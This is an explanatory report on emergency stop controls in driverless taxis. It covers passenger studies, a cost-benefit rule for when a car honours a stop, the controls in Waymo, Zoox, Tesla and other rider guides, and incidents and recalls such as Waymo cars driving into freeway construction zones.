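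The need that came up most often among participants was clear information about the emergency. The second was a safe way to get out, which included an emergency stop button. Participants seem to have seen stopping mainly as a step towards leaving the car, so a quick stop in a traffic lane with the doors locked might not solve their problem. For the fire, the Department for Transport recommends a button that passengers can find by touch as well as sight, and a car that stops where they can get out safely.

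The same emergency can also call for different responses from different people. One participant with ADHD said other passengers might be safer staying in the car, but someone with ADHD might have to get out. Four people who never used the internet or a smartphone preferred familiar methods, such as lowering the window to ask for help or waiting for instructions from the taxi company. A pregnant participant said she would not want to jump from a window even if she could break it.

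The study could not measure how well participants would judge when to stop, because the researchers had switched off the functions of the hand controllers and nobody could press a stop button. It therefore provides no data on reaction times, the rate of needless stops, or whether a frightened person would find the control. The moderator also gave participants some background to each scene, whereas a real passenger would first have to notice that something was wrong. None of the scenes showed a moving taxi heading for a danger on the road that it had failed to detect.

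Of the 83 people who answered a later questionnaire, 82% agreed that they had felt as if they were there. That may have made their answers more thoughtful, but it doesn't show that they would do the same in a real fire. Participants often described what other people would need rather than what they would need themselves, and some groups had only one representative. The study is useful for designing controls, but it can't show how often passengers would be right to stop the car.

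### Passengers who are asleep or drunk

The UK researchers excluded people with dementia and anyone taking medication that might slow their reactions. Taxi operators can't screen passengers this way, and many people will use automated taxis because they are too tired or drunk to drive.

Austin's emergency services recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, according to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Officials in Austin said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. Neither figure is a rate, because the companies do not publish how often their passengers fall asleep.

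The calls usually begin after the taxi has arrived. Remote staff speak to the passenger through the car's speakers and check the cabin cameras. If the passenger doesn't respond, company rules often require staff to call 911. In Austin, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack if staff can't tell whether the passenger is breathing. One passenger in Los Angeles woke to find firefighters at the door nearly an hour after a six-minute trip ended.

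Only about 3% of the Austin calls led to a trip to hospital. If help had to be sent either every time or never, sending it every time would do less harm only if missing a real emergency were more than about 32 times as harmful as a wasted call. That is easy to believe when someone may have stopped breathing, but wasted calls also take ambulance crews away from other patients. A low chance of real need is therefore not enough reason to ignore a call or a passenger's request to stop.

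Passengers who are asleep can't use a stop button. Someone who wakes suddenly in a moving car may be able to press it, but won't have seen what led up to that moment. A drunk passenger may take longer to notice a danger and may also be more likely to imagine one. None of these studies measured how often drunk passengers press a stop control or how often they are right to, so any rule that ignored drunk passengers would be based on guesswork.

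### When to honour a stop

The earlier comparison of harms also gives a rule for honouring a stop. With *p* now the chance that the person has seen a real danger that the car missed, *H* the harm avoided and *h* the harm of a needless stop, the car should stop when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*h*

If the harm avoided is ten times the harm caused, this becomes 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11 (about 9%). Suppose passengers request 100 stops, each needless stop causes one unit of harm, and each justified stop avoids ten. If 10 of the stops are justified, obeying every request avoids 100 units of harm and causes 90. If only 8 are justified, it avoids 80 and causes 92.

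The threshold rises to about 17% if a passenger reacts so late that braking prevents only half the harm, because *H* falls to five times *h*. It falls to about 1% if nobody is close behind and *h* is only a hundredth of *H*. For smoke or illness, *p* should be the chance that the problem is real.

The value of *p* itself depends on three rates. Let *m* be the number of dangers the car misses per million kilometres, *c* the share of these that the passenger notices and responds to in time, and *f* the number of needless stops over the same distance. Then

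*p* = *mc* / (*mc* + *f*)

The figures below are invented, but they show how much *p* can vary.

| Passenger and car | Missed dangers, *m* | Share caught, *c* | Needless stops, *f* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive passenger in an early model | 20 | 50% | 50 | 17% |
| Same passenger in a much better car | 2 | 50% | 50 | 2% |
| Passenger looking up from a phone in the early model | 20 | 10% | 50 | 4% |
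| Attentive passenger in the better car in heavy rain | 40 | 50% | 100 | 17% |

With a threshold of 9%, the early model should obey the attentive passenger, but the much better car should not, except in heavy rain. The better car misses so few dangers that most of the remaining presses are mistakes. This result suggests that a passenger's authority should not depend only on the passenger.

Inattention doesn't always lower *p*. Someone absorbed in a phone notices fewer dangers but may also press the button needlessly less often. If *f* falls from 50 to 10 in the third row, *p* rises to 17%, the same as for the attentive passenger.

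A passenger who brakes when the car is approaching something unusual, such as roadworks or an overturned lorry, is more likely to have caught a mistake than one who brakes on an empty road. But, as with the misread beam, the car's own confidence is not a reliable sign of whether it has made a mistake. Its makers would have to estimate *m* from crashes, near misses and independent tests in similar conditions.

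Designers can also raise *p* by preventing needless stops. In the table, obeying the attentive passenger in the better car becomes worthwhile if *f* falls below 10. A display of what the car has detected might have reassured some of the Japanese participants who worried about distant traffic. Separate controls for minor requests would also help.

A car applying this rule could still make two mistakes examined in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, a 2017 paper by Milli and colleagues. It could misjudge how rational the passenger is, which would distort *p*, or overlook something the passenger cares about, which would make *H* too small. The paper suggests that machines that decide when to obey should still lean towards obedience. That seems sensible for passengers' stops, since nobody has yet measured *p* for them.

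Fleet operators could begin to measure *p* by recording every stop, the passenger's reason and what the software had detected, then asking independent reviewers to judge whether the stop was needed. A justified stop may prevent the crash that would have shown it was needed, so counting only stops followed by a collision or an obvious fault would underestimate *p* and make passengers look less reliable than they are.

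## How stop controls have worked in driverless taxis

No driverless taxi company appears to have published a record of when passengers used the stop controls, why they did, and what happened. The public evidence comes from rider guides, interviews and news reports. The guides describe how the controls should work, but most accounts of rides that went wrong leave out whether the passenger used them.

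### What a rider can press

Waymo's Jaguar taxis have a brake pedal, but Waymo has told riders not to touch the pedals or the steering wheel. A rider who wants to stop early taps "Pull over" in the phone app or under the cabin preferences on the car's screen, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. The car then looks for a safe place to stop, and the rider can cancel the request on the way. An apparently earlier version of the page puts the button directly on the passenger screen. If that version is earlier, a rider without a phone in hand now has to look for the button in the menu that also contains the temperature and legroom settings.

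A separate Support button connects the rider to Waymo's staff. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that other staff can send guidance to a Waymo when it meets something it can't handle, but they don't directly control it. PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber* reports that the ride stops if anyone tries to sit in the driver's seat or touches the controls there. That may be the closest thing to a working brake pedal in a Waymo, but a passenger in the back would have to unbuckle and climb forward in a moving car to use it.

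Zoox's purpose-built taxi has a touchscreen with a "Pull Over" button at each of its four seats. According to Zoox's *Rider Manual*, staff speak to the riders over the car's audio to confirm the request, and the car "will then pull over" at the earliest safe opportunity. Taken literally, this means the car doesn't look for a place to stop until staff have spoken to the riders. The manual also warns that the car may not pull over immediately. The illuminated Emergency Call Button above each row of seats only calls staff, who can then send the car a request to pull over. The call may take a moment to connect.

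In the Model Y, one of Tesla's two kinds of taxi, riders tap "Pull Over" on the touchscreen or in the app, and the car stops at the nearest safe location, according to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*. If the car detects a collision, it should automatically stop in its lane and call staff. Tesla tells riders to tap "Pull Over" if the car is still moving after a collision. This advice is questionable if somebody might be under the car, because in the Cruise crash the car's attempt to pull over caused further injury.

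Tesla's Cybercab, on the road since September 2026, has two seats and no pedals or steering wheel. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes three ways to end a ride early:

- The rider can tap "Pull Over" on the touchscreen or in the app, which is meant for situations that are not immediately dangerous.
- A physical Stop button between the ceiling lights also asks the car to pull over, and connects the rider to staff. Tesla reserves it for emergencies, although the car's response seems to be the same.
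- Pulling the door lever firmly and all the way up releases the door mechanically. The car then ends the trip and stops in its lane "as soon as safely possible".

The lever is the only control in any of these guides that lets a rider stop the car in its lane. At high speed, such as on a highway, the car might pull over instead, but Tesla doesn't give the speed at which this changes. Tesla recommends the lever for imminent danger, or if the car has not stopped after a request to pull over. This is the closest existing design to one in which a passenger first requests a stop and then insists on it. However, the passenger has to unlatch a door in a moving car to do so, and a light pull does nothing. The guide also doesn't suggest that the lever has its own connection to the brakes, so it may still depend on software that has misread the road.

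Tesla also has a more direct stop command for its employees. Teslarati describes a ride in Austin where the safety monitor in the front passenger seat pressed "Stop in Lane" on the touchscreen because the car seemed to have trouble with a delivery van parking ahead. Neither of Tesla's rider pages lists that button. Some Cybercab riders have found an on-screen panel with a joystick, a stop button and a horn, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*. The panel did not work for the two riders who tried it, because it is locked and emergency crews have to call Tesla to unlock it.

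Motional, a Hyundai group company, put physical buttons below each passenger screen in the taxi it described in *Designing a Familiar and Intuitive Driverless Robotaxi Experience* (2021). One starts the ride, one calls staff and one signals the car to pull over safely. Two more buttons on the ceiling place a priority call. The buttons have raised shapes so that blind riders can tell them apart. The description predates Motional's pilot on Uber, so the controls may have changed.

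MOIA, Volkswagen's ride service, still uses safety drivers. It tells riders that a red "SOS/Stop" button above the seat connects them to the control centre immediately. Despite the button's name, MOIA doesn't say that it stops the vehicle. MOIA can exclude riders from the trial for repeated or false use, which will discourage pranks but may also discourage someone who is only fairly sure that something is wrong.

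The best evidence on stop controls in taxis run by Apollo Go and its Chinese competitors comes from *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026). Deng and He rode in the taxis and looked for the controls.

| Taxi | What stops the car | What only calls staff | Kind of stop | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | "Pull over" in the app or a screen menu | Support button | Pull-over | When the car finds a safe spot |
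| Zoox | "Pull Over" on each seat's screen | Overhead Emergency Call Button | Pull-over | After staff confirm, at the earliest safe opportunity |
| Tesla Model Y | "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app | Support button | Pull-over | At the nearest safe location |
| Tesla Cybercab, buttons | "Pull Over", or the ceiling Stop button | Support button | Pull-over | As soon as safely possible, later on a highway |
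| Tesla Cybercab, door lever | Lever pulled fully up | None | In lane, or perhaps a pull-over at high speed | As soon as safely possible |
| Motional, 2021 design | Button below each screen | Button below each screen, and two on the ceiling | Pull-over | Not stated |
| MOIA | Not stated | "SOS/Stop" and support buttons above the seat | Not stated | The call is immediate |
| Apollo Go and other Chinese taxis | No clearly visible button on the ride where a researcher needed one | Phone icon on the screen | A remote driver decides | Not stated |

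None of the companies specifies how quickly or within what distance a car will stop. "As soon as safely possible" could mean three seconds on an empty street or several minutes on a freeway without a shoulder.

Almost every stop control lets the car choose how and where to stop, as in the third view, so it shares that view's weakness when the car is making a mistake.

### A researcher who could not find the button

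Deng and He interviewed 18 people who had taken a driverless taxi in China within the past six months, 16 of them with Apollo Go. The researchers also took 22 rides on several services in three cities between October 2025 and January 2026, and kept diaries.

On one of these rides, the taxi began to drive abnormally slowly. Deng panicked and wanted to stop it and get out, but saw no emergency button and could not think what to do. Eventually Deng found a phone icon on the screen and explained the problem to customer service, and a remote safety driver took over and stopped the car. Nobody told Deng what had gone wrong. The paper doesn't name the company or report how long it took to stop the car.

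The stop succeeded, but it depended on a working screen, a network connection, a staff member who understood the problem and a second person to drive. A passenger with smoke in the cabin might not have had time for this process. The Wuhan failure of March 2026, in which dozens of Apollo Go cars reportedly lost their connection at once, shows how it could fail entirely. It is also unclear whether stopping made anyone safer, since a stationary car is usually a bigger hazard than a slow one.

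Deng and He then inspected the safety features and found them poorly explained. The safety video did not play on every trip, and its text was small and in a "cute" style. It told riders to open the door in an emergency by pressing a release button, but a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice. Pony.ai's taxis had an inconspicuous SOS button above the front passenger seat, but the researchers could find nothing in the car that mentioned it.

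Riders reported similar problems. One interviewee had looked for an SOS or help button but had not seen one anywhere obvious. Another, who had taken at least ten Apollo Go rides, wanted "a real and physical button" to call for rescue in case the network failed. A physical button would still need a network to call for rescue, although one wired to stop the car would not.

The interviews also include a real version of the motorway case. One rider's taxi came across a bag that looked large, probably because the wind had puffed it up. The car put on its hazard lights and stopped in the middle of the road. This time the software made the needless stop, and the passenger could see that the bag was harmless but had no way to tell the car to carry on.

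One interviewee said she paid more attention to the road in a driverless taxi than with a human driver because she felt more responsible. If many riders do the same, they may catch more of the car's mistakes than one would expect of passengers. But all 18 interviewees were volunteers between 19 and 29, and most were recruited through social media. Their interviews can show that emergency controls are hard to find, but not how often riders need one or how older and disabled riders would manage.

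### Elliot Slade's ride

*Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026) describes a trip that Elliot Slade and his fiancée took home to San Francisco along Highway 101 in May 2026. About five minutes into the trip, their Waymo reached a construction zone, where it tried to merge, went through the cones and accelerated. A highway patrol car chased it while someone shouted "Stop Waymo". The taxi eventually left the closed lanes, took an exit and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

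News Times' *20 seconds of terror* (2026) reports that Slade told CBS the car sped along the construction lane at 70 mph (about 113 km/h) for roughly 20 seconds. It would have covered about 630 m in that time. The couple had at first thought the car was malfunctioning and filmed it, expecting it to pull over. When it sped up instead, they thought they were going to die.

None of these accounts establishes whether either passenger tapped "Pull over". Slade's complaint that "no one was picking up" suggests that their calls for help went unanswered, but nobody reports how long they tried. In posts quoted by Charles in *Waymo Passenger Documents Terrifying Ride As Robotaxi Flees Police*, Slade described a voice, apparently a remote operator, telling them to keep their seatbelts on just before the car entered the zone. Staff next spoke to them after the car had stopped, when a representative said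 the experience had looked stressful and asked whether they wanted to continue the journey.

If the couple tapped "Pull over", the car may have left the freeway in response. If they didn't, the button might not have helped much. It relies on the car to find a safe spot, and this car had just driven at 70 mph in a closed lane full of construction trucks. It might have stopped among the trucks or continued to the exit, as it did.

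A control that braked the car in its lane would have had a clearer effect. At a firm but manageable 4 m/s², the car would have stopped in about 8 seconds and 120 m. The cones had closed the lane to ordinary traffic, which reduced the usual danger from behind. The driver of the patrol car behind would have had to brake, but was also trying to get the taxi to stop. Workers and trucks were ahead. By the earlier comparison of harms, a passenger's stop should have taken effect, because it was likely to be needed and could have done fairly little harm.

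Most of the details come from Slade, who was frightened at the time, and the 20-second figure is an estimate. The central claim is still credible because Waymo's own recall describes the same error.

### Two recalls and a freeway ban

Similar incidents had happened before Slade's ride. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, lists one in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April. In each, a Waymo drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure, according to The Washington Times (2026). Slade posted about his ride on 19 May, so his car was probably one of the seven.

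Waymo paused its freeway rides that week and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The company said the cause could be the software failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

The second cause is relevant to who should control the brakes. When a car drives through cones to avoid merging into fast traffic, its software has compared two dangers incorrectly. Software that could limit a passenger's braking because of the van behind would have to make the same kind of comparison. Waymo's recall doesn't prove that software would misjudge a braking command, but it is evidence that this kind of judgement can fail in several cars on the same day.

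On 16 June, Waymo began updating the software to recognise and avoid construction zones, according to the notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Three cars still entered the closure near Burlingame about five months later. After that and the attempt to pass a patrol car, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways, Campbell (2026) reported on 17 November in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

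Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States. It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 20 November it issued another recall, for mistakes in closed freeway lanes and at junctions where a person is directing traffic. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that the remedy is again a software update.

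It is unclear whether anyone aboard the other cars, in April, May or November, tried to stop them, and some of the cars may have been empty. The accounts of both recalls concern how the software interprets the road and mention no change to the passengers' controls. Putting the software first is reasonable, because preventing the mistake protects road workers as well as passengers. But after the first update failed to prevent it, a better stop control would have been a useful backup.

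While freeway rides are banned, Waymo's "Pull over" button should work better than it did on Highway 101. On city streets, a car can usually find somewhere to pull over within a few hundred metres, and stopping in lane is less dangerous.

### Cars that went in circles

Some passengers have been unable to end a ride, though they were in no immediate danger. A Tesla in Austin kept circling a busy car park because it could not find the exit, according to InsideEVs' *A Tesla Robotaxi Kept Driving In Circles, Stumped By A Parking Lot*. The safety monitor in the front seat did nothing, and the rider called support staff, who helped the car out. In a similar earlier case in Arizona, reported in January 2025, a Waymo kept circling while its passenger talked to staff. It is unclear whether either passenger tried the pull-over button first.

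At car-park speed, stopping in lane would have been almost harmless, and a brake that always took effect would have stopped the car in a second or two. A request to pull over is less certain to work, because a car that can't find its way out of a car park may also have trouble choosing a place to stop there. Both passengers seem to have wanted to reach their destinations, though, which may explain why they called for help.

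In April 2026, a Tesla robotaxi carrying a passenger in Dallas missed an exit and joined a highway where traffic was moving at 80 to 90 mph (roughly 130 to 145 km/h), according to Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026). The car then slowed down, and its screen showed it was looking for a safe place to pull over. A support agent came on the line, but the connection failed within seconds. Later, 2.6 miles from the destination, the car circled a hotel five times before staff intervened, which took several more minutes.

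The Miami Herald does not report whether the rider, Chris Ramos, had asked the car to pull over on the highway. If he had, his request made things worse, because the car slowed in very fast traffic while it searched for a place to stop. Otherwise, the car created that danger without any request from him.

The touchscreen also froze on a message telling Ramos to exit safely while the car was doing 40 mph, so he couldn't use the map, the music or the air conditioning. He didn't mention the "Pull Over" button, but it is on the same screen and may well have been unusable too. The app would have been his only other way to ask for a stop. A physical button costs little and would still work when the screen freezes, as long as it doesn't depend on the same computer.

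### When a passenger does not press, or should not

In Los Angeles, a Waymo drove a passenger through a police standoff, with a suspect on the ground and officers aiming their weapons. The passenger apparently did nothing to stop the car. InsideEVs' "The Passenger With 0 Survival Instinct Refusing To Stop The Car" reported that many people who watched a video of the incident blamed the passenger, and others insisted that Waymos have no stop button.

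The passenger did not press the button, and may not have known about it or may have frozen. But asking the car to pull over there might have left it beside the suspect, and getting out would have been worse. Once the car was in the middle of the scene, driving on was arguably the better choice. A stop would have been far more useful before the car turned into the street. The case is also difficult for anyone who wants to judge passengers' decisions by counting stops, because a count would leave it out.

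Koopman's concern about passengers trapped in a stationary taxi has also come up in practice. In 2024, a couple in San Francisco sat in a Waymo at night while someone tried to cover its sensors. They tapped Support, and staff spoke to them, according to ABC7 News' *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car*. The person walked away some minutes later. Waymo has told riders that a car may stay where it is until the police arrive. Staying put protects people around the car but leaves the passengers waiting near whoever is threatening them.

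Flood incidents have so far produced little evidence about how passengers use stop controls. The car that led to Waymo's flood recall was empty when it encountered a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A safeguard that relies on passengers would therefore not have helped. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps.

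### Stops in bad places

None of these reports describes a car that ended up in danger because its passenger clearly asked it to stop. In the nearest example, a minor one, one of Deng and He's interviewees chose his drop-off point in the app, and the taxi left him beside 200 m of guardrail. He had to walk along the road with cars passing right next to him. He could not have seen the guardrail on the app's map, and on arrival he had no way to ask the car to go a little farther, as he could have asked a human driver.

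The same thing could easily happen with a pull-over request, because a space that the car's sensors show as clear may still be a poor place to get out, such as beside a locked gate. Passengers can often see this, so letting them reject a stopping place and ask for the next one would avoid some bad stops. Waymo offers something close to this, an option to cancel the request.

Cars that stopped by themselves have caused more trouble. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymos stopped. Some blocked the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them, Fortune (2025) reported. Waymo later told city officials that demand that night had overwhelmed the roughly 70 dispatchers in the Philippines who help cars across its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at SF City Hall*.

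Koopman warned of this in 2022, when he doubted that remote staff could cope with a sudden surge in demand. The dispatchers were helping cars, and a separate team may answer riders' calls. But riders are most likely to call when their car has stopped in a junction, so both teams would face the surge together. A control that only calls staff is therefore weakest in a citywide emergency. Zoox's "Pull Over" button may have the same weakness if the car waits for staff to confirm the request.

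### Whether the controls work when riders need them

No account of these rides clearly describes a passenger pressing a pull-over button because the car was making a dangerous mistake, so the public record doesn't show whether the buttons work in that situation. The only passenger who definitely tried to stop a moving car and succeeded was Deng, who had to do it by phone.

However, news reports are a poor guide to how often the controls succeed, because the press has little reason to cover a rider who feels sick, taps "Pull over" and gets out at the kerb. Waymo had completed more than 20 million trips by the end of 2025, according to Moneywise's *‘We’re going to die right here in the Waymo’*. If one trip in 500 ended with a request to pull over, the company would have records of about 40,000 such stops, most of which probably went smoothly.

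Calls to staff have a worse record, though based on only a few rides. Slade apparently got no answer, and Ramos's call dropped within seconds. Deng, the rider in Austin and the couple in San Francisco reached someone, but nobody timed any of the calls.

The companies must already hold most of the missing information, because the cars log what they do. The most useful figures would be the number of stop requests per million kilometres and the times from the press until the car begins to slow and until it stops. Averages would not be enough, because they can look acceptable even when a few passengers wait much longer than the rest. If 95 of 100 cars stop within 20 seconds and the other five take three minutes, the average is at most 28 seconds. Operators would also have to publish where the cars stopped, whether anything hit them there, how long staff took to answer, and whether the software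 had made a mistake before the passenger pressed the control.

Crash statistics can't fill this gap, because Slade's car hit nobody and a count of crashes per mile would include his ride only as distance driven safely. Koopman told Moneywise that safety data are incomplete if they omit incidents such as driving into floods or illegally passing school buses. He also argued that a company should not count miles driven with old software as evidence that the new version is safe. The same applies to stop controls. If Waymo moved its button from the main screen into a menu, any earlier figures on how quickly riders found it would no longer apply.

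Outsiders could time how long a driverless taxi takes to stop by booking rides on different roads and pressing the stop button. But Zoox's terms forbid riders to test the vehicle or the service without permission, MOIA can exclude people for misusing its controls, and Tesla warns that ending a trip improperly could kill someone. These rules and warnings are sensible for the public, since a needless stop carries some risk. They leave testing to regulators, who could require timed tests before granting a permit.
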